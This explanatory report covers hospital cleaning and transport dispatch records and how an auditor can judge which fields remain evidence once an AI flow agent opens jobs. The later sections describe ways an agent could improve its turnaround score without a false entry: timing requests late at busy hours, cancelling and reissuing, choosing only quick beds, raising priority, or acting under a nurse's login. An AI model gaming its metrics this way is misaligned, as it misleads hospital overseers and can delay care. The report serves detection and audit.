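# Hospital cleaning and transport records when an AI agent makes the request: which fields still count as evidence

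## How hospitals record cleaning and transport jobs

A dispatch record is the row of data that a hospital's software keeps for one cleaning or transport job. It shows when someone requested the job, which worker got it, and when that worker started and finished. Two departments work from these records. Environmental services (EVS) cleans rooms and beds, and patient transport moves people between wards, imaging, operating theatres and the hospital entrance. For a long time, a nurse or clerk nearly always made the request. An AI system can now make it, which changes the record's value as evidence.

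Hospitals time cleaning jobs because patients can't use a bed until it has been cleaned. *EVS Throughput Improvement* (Field, Volle and Ghrayeb, 2019) describes a study of Kishwaukee, a 98-bed hospital in Illinois. After the decision to admit them, emergency patients there waited around 100 minutes to reach an inpatient room on quieter mornings and 292 minutes on the fullest ones. Building another room would have cost one to two million dollars, so the managers first looked at how fast they could turn over existing rooms.

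### One bed, from one patient to the next

Kishwaukee is a good place to follow a bed through cleaning, because Field and colleagues, who were engineering students, shadowed the cleaners before pulling the data.

The vacancy time is when the patient leaves the room, and it may not be recorded anywhere. A charge nurse then enters the discharge in Epic, the hospital's electronic record system, and Epic sends EVS a request to clean the room. The request time, labeled "notify time" in Kishwaukee's data, is when Epic sends that request. It can be later than the vacancy time, for example if a nurse walks the patient down to the exit and enters the discharge only after coming back upstairs.

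Epic next checks whether the technician who covers that part of the hospital is free, then tries a backup. If both are busy, the room waits in a queue unless a manager assigns someone by hand. The assign time is when a technician gets the room. The technician's pager should then go off, but the students found that the pagers often failed. The technician walks to the room and checks in by phone, and the room's status changes to "in progress". This check-in is the scan-in, whether the worker does it by phone, tap or barcode. Completion is when the technician checks out by phone after cleaning and the room's status changes to clean.

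At University of Utah Health, custodians used to make a 30-to-60-second phone call from every discharged room so that the admitting team could tell transport the room was available. A click on an iPad later replaced the call. The next patient's ride to the room is a separate job with its own row.

The row for each cleaning job contains four times: request, assignment, scan-in and completion. Turnaround is the time from request to completion. At Kishwaukee in late 2018, it averaged 181 minutes: 126 from request to assignment, 15 from assignment to scan-in, and 40 from scan-in to completion. Across its parent group, Northwestern Medicine, the same three intervals averaged 50, 7 and 38 minutes.

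Suppose a patient leaves at 13:45 and the nurse enters the discharge at 14:00. At Kishwaukee's average pace, a technician gets the room at 16:06, scans in at 16:21 and finishes at 17:01. The bed is out of use for 196 minutes, of which the record covers 181 and cleaning takes 40. The proportions were similar in a Brazilian intensive care unit. *Assessment of cleaning and disinfection of Intensive Care Unit beds* reports that releasing a bed took an average of 3 hours 10 minutes, while the cleaning itself took 22 to 56 minutes.

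Other hospitals start and stop the clock at slightly different points, so "turnaround" can cover different stretches of time at different hospitals. In the surgical area of a hospital run by Northern Light Health, a group in Maine, staff set the bed's status to "Dirty" on an electronic bed board when the patient leaves, which creates the cleaning task. In *Accelerating Care*, Revis, Alousi and colleagues measured turnaround at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas from receipt of the request until staff had cleaned the room, inspected it and released it to bed control.

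### One wheelchair trip to imaging

Taking a patient from a ward to an X-ray when they can't walk that far is an ordinary transport job. In *Development and evaluation of an intelligent centralized transportation dispatching information system*, Zhang, Xue and Shi (2026) counted 24,545 trips over six months at West China Hospital in Chengdu, 32% of which used a wheelchair. At that hospital, software creates the job from the doctor's order and the imaging appointment. In other hospitals, someone on the ward requests it.

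Northern Light Health's *Capacity Management EVS/Transport Mobile Device Tasks* (2025), a two-page guide for staff, describes the steps that follow a request. The job appears on the device of a transporter who has set their status to "Available" and covers that zone. The transporter taps Accept, which changes the job's status from Requested to Accepted, and goes to fetch the patient. A transporter who taps Reject instead must give a reason. If something holds up the trip, the transporter taps Delay and picks a reason from a list. They tap Start when the job is ready to begin and Complete when it is over. Cleaners use the same app and the same main buttons, so at this hospital group cleaning and transport jobs leave nearly the same record.

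Some systems record both the assignment and the worker's acceptance of it, though the names of the statuses vary. In their slides *Lean Management System*, Anderson and Vasson (2021) describe a Baltimore hospital whose transport jobs pass through five statuses, with a benchmark for the time between each: 9.75 minutes from pending to assigned, 3 to acknowledged, 5 to in progress and 7 to complete. They attribute the total target of 24.75 minutes to the National Association of Healthcare Transport Management.

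| Step | Field and colleagues, cleaning | Northern Light Health, cleaning and transport | Anderson and Vasson, transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the job | Notify | Requested | Pending |
| A worker gets the job | Assign | no separate status | Assigned |
| The worker takes it on | no separate status | Accepted | Acknowledged |
| The worker marks the start | In progress | Start | In progress |
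| The worker marks the end | Clean | Complete | Complete |

A patient transfer can have more steps than its record has fields. For *Enhancement of Intra-hospital patient transfer in medical center hospital* (Meephu, Arwatchananukul and Aunsri, 2023), observers timed 827 transfers at a hospital in Thailand. Their form had spaces for the request, the departure, the arrival, any wait for pick-up, a second arrival and the worker's return to base. A trip to X-ray and back could fill them all. At a London hospital, judging by the averages in *How to Manage Red Alert in Emergency and Disaster Unit*, moving the patient took only about half the time of a porter job. The rest went on finding a free porter and on the porter's walk to the ward.

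Transport managers mostly use three intervals, which Health Data Management's *Performance Measures for Patient Transport in Works* sets out: from the request to the dispatch of a transporter, from assignment to completion, and from request to completion. The article calls the first interval "request time", which can confuse anyone comparing reports, because the request time in a dispatch record is a point in time. Field and colleagues likewise use "assign time" for an interval. The first interval can be very short where software assigns the jobs. Zhang and colleagues report a median dispatch time of 0.57 minutes.

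Hospitals can also time transport jobs against an appointment rather than the request. *Patient Transport in Hospitals* (2024), a literature review, describes time windows, which are the earliest or latest permissible times for picking up or delivering a patient. The choice of measure can greatly affect whether a service looks slow. *Evaluation of an intelligent inpatient transportation system in a large tertiary hospital* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,940 transport requests from about a month at a hospital in Quzhou, China. Jobs took an average of 70 minutes from initiation to completion, but deliveries were on average nearly 14 minutes ahead of their appointments. Both measures varied widely, with standard deviations above 100 minutes. The analysis excluded another 503 requests that lacked essential times.

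### Who relies on these times

Bed managers watch for completion so they can place the next patient. Cleaning managers use turnaround times to set targets and shifts. Kishwaukee wanted to raise the share of rooms done in under 120 minutes from 52% to 75%, and Revis and colleagues report cutting their average from 115 minutes to 68. Contractors have a commercial stake in the same figures. Providence Health Care's *Bed turnaround times* describes joint work on delays with Crothall, its contracted cleaning service, and Crothall (2026) advertises improved turnaround and response times in the transport department at Mount Sinai Queens. Hospitals were therefore already judging staff and contractors partly by records they help to make before AI agents were involved.

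The newest users of these records are people who want to know whether an AI agent helps. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* found hospital groups expanding their use of agents mainly in administrative and operational work. Patient flow is a natural next step, and the press release *Kontakt.io Launches Patient Flow AI to Set a New Standard* (2026) announces a "Patient Flow Agent" that both automates action and tracks outcomes. This is an example of a flow agent, an AI system that acts on bed assignment, discharge or transfer, including by requesting cleaning or transport.

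Published figures for such systems can come from simulation. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026) reports a saving of about 11 minutes per bed assignment on synthetic hospital data. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) states that simulated episodes do not measure time saved, and that claims about time saved need a prospective study in a working hospital. Anyone who runs such a study will probably use the dispatch records, because they already exist.

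If a hospital lets a flow agent request cleaning and then scores the agent by turnaround time, the score depends partly on when the agent chooses to ask, because its request starts the clock. If the agent holds the request until a cleaner is free, turnaround falls, though the bed may have stood empty just as long. Asking early so that EVS can plan raises turnaround, so the agent scores worse for doing something useful. Both can happen without any intent to cheat.

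### What makes a field evidence

The later fields may still have some value as evidence. To judge how much, an auditor has to check whether each field is independent of the agent, accurate, and relevant to the claim at issue. People tend to confuse these criteria, but a field can easily meet one and fail another.

A field is independent if the agent can neither write nor determine its value. A cleaner's scan-in is often independent, depending on who has permission to enter it. The agent's request is not. Fields whose values the system copies or computes from the request, such as the job's priority, are request-derived, and they aren't independent either.

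A recorded time can be inaccurate even when no agent is involved. Kingston Health Sciences Centre in Ontario has described an arrangement in which the cleaner marks a room as clean on arriving, before starting work, so that bed allocators can assign the next patient during the cleaning. As a record of when the cleaning ended, that entry is too early by the full length of the clean. An agent's request time, by contrast, may be correct to the second as a record of when the message was sent. Analysts can also introduce errors. Field and colleagues filled the few blank times in their data with averages, which has little effect on a monthly mean but makes each filled-in value worthless as evidence about that particular room.

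A record also has to be relevant to the question. A scan-in at 16:21 can be independent and accurate without showing whether the patient had left by 14:00, as the agent's request implied, because the patient could have left at 15:30.

The likelihood ratio puts all this on one scale. It is the probability of seeing the entry if the event happened, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event did not:

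likelihood ratio = P(entry | event) / P(entry | no event)

The vertical bar means "given". Your updated odds are the ratio times the odds you gave the event before you saw the entry. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

An AI agent might request cleaning as soon as a doctor signs the discharge order, whether or not the patient has left the bed. The request is then about equally likely with the bed empty or occupied, so its likelihood ratio is near 1 and it gives an auditor almost no evidence of whether the bed was empty.

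A cleaner's scan-in is stronger evidence that a bed is empty than the agent's request is. In an example with made-up numbers, the odds that the bed is empty at a given moment are 4 to 1, or 80%. A scan-in would have appeared by then with probability 0.90 if the bed is empty and 0.05 if it is not, since cleaners seldom start on an occupied bed. The likelihood ratio is 18, so a scan-in raises the odds to 72 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. After the agent's request alone, the probability would still be about 80%.

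The 0.05 matters most, and it isn't zero in practice. SUNY Downstate's *BMS Tiles*, a quick-reference guide from a New York hospital, describes a bed board that reserves red for a bed whose cleaning request somebody has opened and completed with the patient still in it. Presumably the board has a colour for this because it happened fairly often.

A request that isn't independent of the agent can also have a ratio well above 1. This happens if the agent sends the request only after a sensor registers an empty bed. But the evidence then comes from the sensor, and an auditor would have to check that the agent followed that rule.

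An entry's ratio also depends on what the entry is used to show. Kingston's "clean" mark is good evidence that a cleaner had reached the room, but it is useless for showing that the room was clean at that minute. The manager of environment services there used the mark to track how long staff took to arrive.

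## Tracing who or what opened the job

Dispatch records often list the requester of a cleaning job as "system" or "interface", which identifies only the last piece of software in a chain. An auditor needs the first entry in that chain, because whoever or whatever made it started the timing of the job.

### Five ways a job can open

In the simplest case, a person opens the job by requesting it. Northern Light Health's *Capacity Management AdHoc Requests* (2025) covers rooms that need to be cleaned when no discharge or transfer has triggered a cleaning. Staff click a broom icon, choose the location, and set a time or keep the default. The first entry is the request, made by the person who clicked.

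Many jobs open automatically when someone enters a discharge or transfer. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, the first entry is the discharge, after which the electronic record system generates a "bed clean" request and assigns a cleaner on duty in that sector, according to the hospital's *Using Epic's Rover Solution to Improve EVS Productivity*. In Allscripts Patient Flow, a bed-management product, any bed whose status changes to Dirty becomes a cleaning job, whether a discharge, a transfer or something else changed it, according to Allscripts' *Bed Turnover User Guide* (2022).

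When a patient is transferred, the first entry in the cleaning record can come from the ward receiving the patient. Northern Light Health's *Capacity Management Patient Admission/Transfer Requests* (2025) tells the receiving staff to complete the transfer when the patient arrives. The software then sets the old bed to Dirty and creates the cleaning task. The nurse who completes the transfer has seen the patient arrive but hasn't seen the empty bed. Transport jobs can also open automatically. Epic's *Patient Flow* advertises transport requests that the software creates from appointments and transfers, so the first entry may be an imaging booking.

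A real-time location system (RTLS), which uses tags and receivers to record where people or equipment are, can also open a job. TeleTracking's *Integrated Patient Flow Across the Care Continuum* advertises a feature that notifies EVS when a patient's tag shows that they have left. Kontakt.io, which sells location tags and patient-flow software, claims in *Hospital Bed Management System for Rapid Room Turnover* that its system detects when a discharged patient leaves the hospital, before staff document it. The trigger in both products is a sensor reading, but that reading depends on an earlier entry by a person. In the workflow described in HL7's *Real Time Location Services Implementation Guide*, the hospital gives an arriving patient a tag and enters its ID in the patient's record. If someone enters the wrong ID, a correct sensor reading could open a job for the wrong bed.

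Some location triggers start with a person's action. RFID Journal's *Sharp Chula Vista Uses RTLS to Locate Patients, Manage Beds* describes a hospital where a staff member cuts off the patient's tag at discharge and puts it in a box with a beacon, and the software then pages the housekeepers. The request time depends on when somebody cut the tag. In RFID Journal's *RFID Automates Hospital Discharge, Bed Management*, the patient has already left the room by the time the wristband comes off at the front desk.

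An event in one job can also open another. DocGo, a medical transport company, sells software that can notify a hospital's teams when a crew leaves with a patient, so that room turnover can begin (DocGo, *Better Data, Smarter Choices*, 2025). With BedWatch's *Bed Control*, transporters inside the hospital can notify housekeepers as they move a patient out. In Allscripts, when a bed needs two cleaning jobs in sequence, the first cleaner's completion mark opens the second.

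These chains can mix human and software decisions. *Integrating Patient-Centered Perioperative Care Continuum Digital Closed-Loop Management With Overall Every Control* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes operating theatres in Beijing where software uses the progress of the current operation to calculate when to fetch the next patient. The software sends the ward a notice to prepare the patient, which influences when the nurse confirms, but only the nurse's confirmation triggers the transport team. At the same hospital, the end of an operation prompts housekeeping to start cleaning.

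Finally, a flow agent can send the request. If it acts on its own initiative, its request is the first entry. If it responds to a nurse's discharge entry, that entry comes first, and an auditor can use the discharge time in place of the agent's request time. If a fixed rule opens a job two seconds after every discharge, its request time is nearly as good as the discharge time. But when an agent can decide when to ask, its request time may not be close to the discharge time.

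### What vendors claim their agents do

Most public descriptions of flow agents come from the companies that sell them. For an auditor, the important difference is whether a product recommends an action to staff or takes the action itself.

Decision IQ, which TeleTracking (2025) announced in November, belongs mainly to the first group. The company says it simulates discharge priorities, predicts capacity needs and recommends adjustments. TeleTracking's *Helping Patients Get Home Faster*, a case study from University of Louisville Health, describes the hospital using it to send priorities to the wards, where staff act on them. But TeleTracking's wider platform automates discharge triggers, transport requests and cleaning tasks. A hospital with both could have an AI that only makes recommendations and ordinary automation that opens the jobs.

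Kontakt.io's descriptions of its agents are harder to classify. *Implementing Agentic AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes an agent that flags the empty bed and alerts cleaners through their mobile app when a discharge appears in the electronic record. It adds that agents usually prompt the right team but "increasingly" resolve issues themselves. *Kontakt.io Launches Patient Flow AI to Set a New Standard*, the January 2026 announcement of the company's Patient Flow Agent, describes the product as initiating interventions. A month later, *Kontakt.io Unveils Next-Generation AI Solutions to Re-ViVE Care Operations* (2026) describes the same product as giving frontline staff "automated recommendations".

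According to the undated product page *Patient Flow Agent*, the agent sends predicted discharges, flow flags and the names of patients who could move to a lower level of care to the hospital's record system. It also assigns actions such as therapy reminders. Cleaning requests aren't among the examples. The page mentions one-way and two-way integrations, so what the agent can write probably differs between hospitals. An auditor should therefore classify an agent by its account permissions at the hospital being audited rather than by its marketing description.

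Few US hospitals have a fully operational AI command centre. Varghese (2026), in *The CARE Framework*, puts the number at 68 out of 6,093. These centres combine forecasts and alerts with assigned follow-up. Varghese notes that the "AI" in them may be advanced machine learning, simpler predictive rules or older coordination technology.

### When an automatic job starts with the agent

The easiest case to miss is a job recorded as automatic even though the agent made the entry that triggered it. Suppose a hospital lets its agent update bed statuses, and at 14:00 the agent changes a bed to Dirty. A second later, the dispatch software applies its usual rule, opens a cleaning job and lists its own system account as the requester.

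An auditor who searches for the agent's requests won't find this job. Worse, they may put it in the comparison group of ordinary automatic jobs, even though the agent chose its start time just as if it had sent the request directly.

To catch these cases, the auditor can list every entry that opens a job at that hospital and check which ones the agent can write. At Northern Light Health, the list for cleaning would include a direct request, a completed transfer, a manual change to Dirty and a completed discharge. The *CapMan Expired Patient Workflow* gives the completed discharge as the trigger after a patient has died. For transport, the list might include appointments and transfer orders.

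Predicted discharges need a separate check. Allscripts counts pending discharges and transfers over the next six hours as "future" jobs, which gives managers a forecast without opening any cleaning jobs. An agent that only adds to such a forecast doesn't start the timing of a job unless the hospital has set its software to open jobs from predictions.

An agent can also affect the request time without entering anything itself. Suppose it prompts a nurse at 14:00 to enter a discharge, and she does so at 14:02. She could have refused if the patient was still in bed, so her entry remains some evidence that the patient had gone. But the time of her entry isn't fully independent of the agent, because the prompt influenced when she made it. The dispatch record won't show the prompt, so the auditor would need the log of prompts.

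### Following the chain back

The trace starts with the event that created the job, which the screen doesn't always show. In Allscripts, the "Req" box in an expanded job shows who last acted on the request and when, so it may not name the requester. If the agent opens a job and a supervisor then changes its priority, the box will show the supervisor. Completed jobs leave the worklist, and exporting the worklist captures only the jobs listed at that moment. For past jobs, the auditor should ask for the underlying database rows and their change history.

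The next step is to find out whether the account that created the job belongs to a person or is a service account, which is a login that software uses. The hospital's IT department should be able to say which program uses each service account. If several programs share an account, its name can't show which of them made the request.

When the account belongs to an interface between two systems, the auditor needs the message that came through it. Hospital systems commonly exchange data on patient movements using the HL7 (Health Level Seven) version 2 standard. A discharge is message type A03, a transfer is A02 and a bed status update is A20. The auditor looks for a message about the same bed sent just before the job opened. Its header identifies the application that sent it, and its event segment has an optional field for the ID of the operator who made the entry.

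The event segment can also hold both the time someone recorded the event and the time it occurred. A nurse who enters a discharge at 14:00 for a patient who left at 13:45 can record both times. If the dispatch system copies only the time of entry, the message is better evidence of when the patient left than the job record is.

Newer systems may use FHIR, a later HL7 standard that organises health data into units called resources. A Task resource can represent the job, a Provenance resource can record where data came from, and an AuditEvent resource can log an action in a system. A hospital may use none of these for cleaning or transport, so the auditor should check before relying on them.

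| Record | Fields to read | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| HL7 A02, A03 or A20 message | MSH-3 | The application that sent the message |
| HL7 A02, A03 or A20 message | EVN-5 | The operator who made the entry |
| HL7 A02, A03 or A20 message | EVN-2 and EVN-6 | When someone recorded the event, and when it occurred |
| FHIR Task | requester, authoredOn | Who or what asked for the job, and when |
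| FHIR Task | basedOn | The earlier order or request that the job fulfils |
| FHIR Provenance | agent.who, agent.onBehalfOf | Who or what acted, and for whom |
| FHIR Provenance | entity | The earlier data that the entry used |
| FHIR AuditEvent | agent.who, agent.requestor | The account involved, and whether it initiated the action |
| FHIR AuditEvent | source.observer, recorded | The system that logged the action, and when |

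The word "agent" in these FHIR fields means any participant, including a person. A Task's requester can be a device, a category that includes software, so the standard allows a record to name a flow agent. But a dispatch system could also record the interface as the requester of every automatic job, and the auditor would still not know who or what opened each one.

If the message or resource doesn't identify the origin, the audit log of the system where the triggering entry was made is the last place to look. In an invented example, a job opens at 14:00:03 under an interface account. The matching A20 message, sent at 14:00:02, lists the hospital's record system as the sender but has no operator ID. The record system's audit log shows that the flow agent's account changed the bed to Dirty at 14:00:01, so the agent opened the job automatically by changing the bed's status.

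The auditor can stop at an entry that no earlier entry triggered. It's best to trace the entries soon after the job, because hospitals may keep interface messages for a limited time.

### When the requester is missing or wrong

The trace fails if the agent uses a person's login. The job, the message and the audit log may then all show the name of a nurse who didn't make the request. The nurse's real requests also become weaker evidence, because an auditor can't tell them apart from the agent's.

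The likelihood ratio shows how much the auditor loses. In a made-up example, the nurse requests cleaning for 80% of beds that are empty and 10% of beds that are still occupied, so her request has a ratio of 8. The agent requests cleaning for 80% of beds either way, so its request has a ratio of 1. Now suppose each of them handles half the beds under the nurse's name. The chance of a request is still 80% for an empty bed, but for an occupied bed it is the average of 10% and 80%, or 45%:

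0.80 / 0.45 ≈ 1.8

If the bed has an 80% chance of being empty before any request, a request known to come from the nurse raises that to 97%, while one made under the shared login raises it only to about 88%.

Other logs may help to distinguish the agent's requests from the nurse's. Requests made under the nurse's name while she was off shift, or sent from a server when she works at a ward computer, probably came from the agent. But these clues won't show who opened every job. Giving the agent a separate account avoids the problem, and Provenance can still record that the agent acted on a nurse's behalf.

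A reporting extract can lose the same information even when the full record contains it. Analysts often want only the four times and the bed, so the extract may leave out the requester. Manual, automatic and agent-opened jobs then look alike. A request time within a second of a discharge suggests an automatic job, but it doesn't show who entered the discharge. DocGo's software lets hospitals filter transport reports by requester and request source, and logs every change to a ride request or time stamp. Cleaning extracts need at least the creating account, the source of the request and an ID that links the row to its trigger.

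### Fields that come from the request

When the agent opened the job, the fields derived from the request may also be the agent's own statements. Even the row's existence shows only that something requested a cleaning, not that the bed was empty or dirty. A cancelled job doesn't show that nobody cleaned, either. Northern Light Health's *Capacity Management EMMC PeriOp Process* (2024) tells surgical staff who have cleaned a bay themselves to cancel the request and give the reason that the room is already clean.

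The location is usually copied from the request or its trigger. For manual transport at Northern Light Health, the starting point defaults to the patient's current location in the system. The requester chooses the destination and can also change the mode of transport or ask for more than one transporter. If an agent fills in the form, these choices are evidence of what it asked for, but the trip may have gone differently.

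Priority and cleaning type can also come from the request, but people may change them later. Allscripts lets staff edit both while a job is unassigned, so the final value could be the agent's choice or a supervisor's correction, and only the change history would show which. Cleaning type may also come from the patient's chart. Epic advertises software that takes the required cleaning protocol from the isolation information there. That value is independent of the agent if the agent can't edit the isolation information or override the result.

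The ready time is the earliest time the job can start, which may differ from the request time. For example, a requester can ask at 14:00 for cleaning at 15:00. If the agent sets the ready time, it is the agent's forecast or instruction, even if the column heading suggests that someone checked the room.

Total duration depends on the request even when a cleaner records the completion, because the agent still sets the start time. Escalation flags have the same weakness if their timer starts at the request. Allscripts lets hospitals set the delay before an escalation, for example 10 minutes, so an agent that makes the request early could trigger an escalation while the patient is still in bed.

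| How the job opened | First entry in the chain | Who or what made it | Is the request time independent of the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual request | The request | Nurse, clerk or other staff | Yes, unless the agent prompted it or used the person's login |
| Discharge, transfer or bed status entered by staff | That entry | Usually a nurse | Yes, unless the agent prompted it or controls when the job opens |
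| Discharge, transfer or bed status entered by the agent | That entry | Flow agent | No, even if the record labels the job automatic |
| Location trigger | A tag reading, or a person removing the tag | Sensor or staff member | Yes, if the agent can't create, delay or block the alert |
| Event in another job | A mark such as departure or completion | Transporter, ambulance crew or cleaner | Usually, even if the agent requested the earlier job |
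| Agent's request after a discharge entered by staff | The discharge | Usually a nurse | No, but the discharge time may be |
| Agent's request on its own initiative | The request | Flow agent | No |

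## Measuring how the request time changes turnaround scores

When a flow agent opens a cleaning job, it also sets the start time for its own turnaround score. Four timestamps are enough to calculate how much the score depends on when the agent opens the job: vacancy (V), request (R), scan-in (S) and completion (C). The assign time falls between R and S and does not appear in the formulas.

### Recorded turnaround and true empty time

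In these symbols:

recorded turnaround = C − R

A hospital short of beds cares more about how long the bed is out of use, which runs from vacancy to completion:

true empty time = C − V = (R − V) + (C − R)

The true empty time is therefore the recorded turnaround plus R − V, the gap between the patient leaving and the request. The cleaning itself runs from the scan-in:

cleaning duration = C − S

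Cleaning duration isn't calculated from the request time, R, so an agent can't change it just by choosing when to ask. Recorded turnaround is the completion time minus R, so each minute of delay before the request shortens it by a minute, unless the completion time also changes.

The dispatch record has R, S and C but not V, so nobody can calculate R − V from it. Two beds could have identical rows, with a request at 14:00, scan-in at 16:21 and completion at 17:01, even if one patient left at 13:55 and the other at 12:30. The first bed was empty for 186 minutes and the second for 271, but both have a recorded turnaround of 181 minutes. Collecting more rows doesn't help, because V has to come from another source, such as a location tag.

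If the agent makes the request before the patient leaves, R − V is negative. The formula still holds, and the recorded turnaround is longer than the true empty time.

### How much of Kishwaukee's turnaround depends on the request

The Kishwaukee study by Field and colleagues, students at Northern Illinois University, shows how much of a real turnaround figure depends on R. Their baseline covers 1 September to 31 December 2018, and they measured again in April 2019. The averages are in minutes:

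| Hospital and period | Request to assignment | Assignment to scan-in | Scan-in to completion | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Medicine, late 2018 | 50 | 7 | 38 | 95 |
| Kishwaukee, late 2018 | 126 | 15 | 40 | 181 |
| Kishwaukee, April 2019 | 41 | 11 | 42 | 94 |

Workers record both the start and the end of only one interval, the time from scan-in to completion. At Kishwaukee in 2018, this interval made up 40 of the 181 minutes of turnaround time, or 22%. The other 141 minutes ran from the request to scan-in. Kishwaukee's turnaround was 86 minutes longer than the group average, but its cleaning time was only two minutes longer, so nearly all of the difference arose before cleaning started.

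The improvement by April also came almost entirely from shorter waits for assignment. Average turnaround fell by 87 minutes, and the average time from request to assignment fell by 85. Kishwaukee had moved a technician to a midday shift, scheduled more bed cleaning early in the evening shift, and adopted a rule for calling extra staff when about six beds were waiting. Those changes explain the drop well, but the averages could have looked much the same if an agent had taken over the requests in the same months and started sending them much later.

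Kishwaukee's data allow a partial check. Besides the four job times, the extract has an "effective" time for the patient's discharge and the gap between that time and the request. If the gap grows, requests are going out later. But the effective time isn't V, because a nurse who walks the patient out before entering the discharge will enter it late.

Kishwaukee's target used a different score, the share of rooms done in under 120 minutes. The five other hospitals in the comparison scored between 74.3% and 94.3%. Kishwaukee's share was just over half and its average was 181 minutes, so some very long jobs must have pulled the average up. If a shift in R takes 30 minutes off every recorded turnaround, the average falls by 30 minutes, but the share rises only because of jobs previously recorded at between 120 and 150 minutes.

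The students filled in blank times with averages, which can also distort the share. A row with all three intervals blank would get 181 minutes and count as a missed target, even though most real jobs met it. The students had few blanks, so the effect on their figures was probably small.

### A request sent 30 minutes late

In an average Kishwaukee job, if the patient leaves at 14:00 and the request goes out immediately, a cleaner scans in at 16:21 and finishes at 17:01. The recorded turnaround and the true empty time are both 181 minutes.

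Now suppose the agent sends the request at 14:30. If the cleaners were all busy and would have reached the room at 16:21 anyway, the job still finishes at 17:01. The recorded turnaround falls to 151 minutes, a 17% improvement, although the bed is still empty for 181 minutes.

If the cleaner also starts half an hour later, the job finishes at 17:31. The recorded turnaround is still 181 minutes, but the bed has been empty for 211, so the score leaves out the half hour added by the delay.

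Most delays will fall somewhere between these cases. Let d be the delay in minutes and k the share of it that carries through to the completion:

change in recorded turnaround = −(1 − k) × d

change in true empty time = k × d

| k | Recorded turnaround | True empty time |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the cleaner starts when they would have anyway | 151 | 181 |
| 0.5: the cleaner starts 15 minutes later | 166 | 196 |
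| 1: the cleaner starts 30 minutes later | 181 | 211 |

k depends on how busy the cleaners are. At Kishwaukee, requests began to outpace assignments before the 15:00 shift change, and the team didn't catch up until about 19:00. If an agent delayed every request in those hours by the same amount, the cleaners could still clean the beds in the same order and at about the same times. k would be close to 0, and average turnaround would fall by nearly the full delay. On a quiet morning with a cleaner free, cleaning would start later by about the length of the delay, so k would be close to 1 and the score would barely change. An agent can therefore improve its turnaround score by delaying requests at busy times, usually without worsening it if it also delays them at quiet times.

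A delay can also add more waiting time than its own length, which makes k greater than 1. At the time of the study, Kishwaukee had 11 cleaning staff on the evening shift and one on the night shift. A request that slips from 22:30 to 23:00 could miss the evening team and have to wait for the one night cleaner. Held requests also make the queue look shorter than it is. If the hospital calls for help when six beds are waiting, and the agent is holding back requests for three of them, the help may come late.

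### Other ways to move the score without a false entry

An early request can help the hospital without improving the turnaround score, which is counted from the request. Across Northwestern Medicine, a cleaner scans in an average of 57 minutes after the request and finishes 38 minutes later, for a turnaround of 95 minutes. An agent that knows a patient will leave at 14:00 might request cleaning at 13:30. If the cleaner then comes 30 minutes sooner, the bed is ready at 15:05 and has been empty for 65 minutes instead of 95, but the recorded turnaround is still 95. If the cleaner comes no sooner, the bed is still empty for 95 minutes, but the recorded turnaround rises to 125 and the job misses a 120-minute target.

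People also distort turnaround times by making requests early. Field and colleagues learned that doctors at Kishwaukee often requested inpatient beds for emergency patients well before the lab results and other information were ready. Bed managers couldn't complete those requests until the information arrived, so the time they appeared to spend on them included the wait.

When a job is cancelled and requested again, its turnaround is measured from the new request. Suppose the agent requests cleaning at 14:00, cancels at 16:00 and immediately sends a new request. The cleaner scans in at 16:21 and finishes at 17:01. The new job has a turnaround of 61 minutes, and if the analysts exclude cancelled jobs, the first two hours aren't counted. An ordinary search for duplicates may not find the pair. Field and colleagues matched rows on the patient's encounter ID and the date and time of the request,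 but a reissued request has a new time. To count the full wait, the auditor has to link jobs by bed and patient stay, then measure from the earliest valid request.

An agent can also improve its average by choosing which beds to request. Suppose ten beds need cleaning. Six will take 90 minutes from request to completion and four will take 240, so the average is 150 minutes. If the agent requests the six quick ones and leaves the rest to nurses, the agent's average is 90 and the nurses' is 240, although no bed is ready any sooner. At Kishwaukee, an agent could have gained a similar advantage by leaving the mid-afternoon beds to the nurses.

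Raising a bed's priority moves it up the queue and makes other beds wait longer. Suppose the agent and a nurse each request cleaning for a different bed at 14:00, and the only cleaner becomes free at 15:00 and takes 40 minutes per bed. The first bed cleaned has a turnaround of 100 minutes, and the second has 140. The agent can cut its own bed's turnaround from 140 minutes to 100 by raising that bed's priority, but the average for the two beds stays at 120. If the hospital sets different targets for urgent and routine jobs, changing the priority may also change which target applies.

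Each of these changes leaves a pattern in the data, but ordinary events can produce the same pattern:

| Change | Pattern in the data | Possible honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late request | A longer gap between discharge entry and request, with a shorter wait for assignment | A slow interface, or ward staff clearing equipment first |
| Early request | Requests that come before the discharge entry, with long waits before scan-in | Giving EVS time to plan |
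| Cancel and reissue | Two jobs for one bed after a single departure, with the second request soon after the cancellation | A discharge that fell through, or a request for the wrong bed |
| Choosing beds | The agent's share of vacated beds varies by hour, ward or type of cleaning | The hospital has switched the agent on in only some wards |
| Changing priority | More urgent jobs from the agent, and longer waits for beds that other people requested | A patient who urgently needs that bed |

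To find the last two patterns, an auditor needs data on every bed that needed cleaning. An auditor who looks only at the agent's own jobs will miss the beds it left out and the beds it postponed.

### Disputed clock starts in English ambulance services

English ambulance services had similar problems with human staff. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examines a target to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. From 2002 to 2005, the target counted toward a published star rating for each ambulance trust, the NHS body that runs the service in an area. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Three trusts met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05.

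Officially, the clock started once staff had established the details of the call, so the trust's own staff determined the start, and the time they spent asking questions didn't count. In 2005 the Department of Health moved the start to the moment the call reached the control room. The following year, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some hadn't started the clock as soon as they received the call. Others had used clocks that showed different times, or changed a call's category after the job to fit the response time.

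It's hard to say how much of the improvement was real. NHS inspectors found that staff had manually "corrected" response times in about a third of trusts, but estimated that this improved performance by at most 6%. Reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so the corrections can't explain most of the largest gains. But the estimate doesn't cover late clock starts or the choice of category, which Bevan and Hamblin found more troubling. The share of emergency calls placed in category A varied fivefold between trusts.

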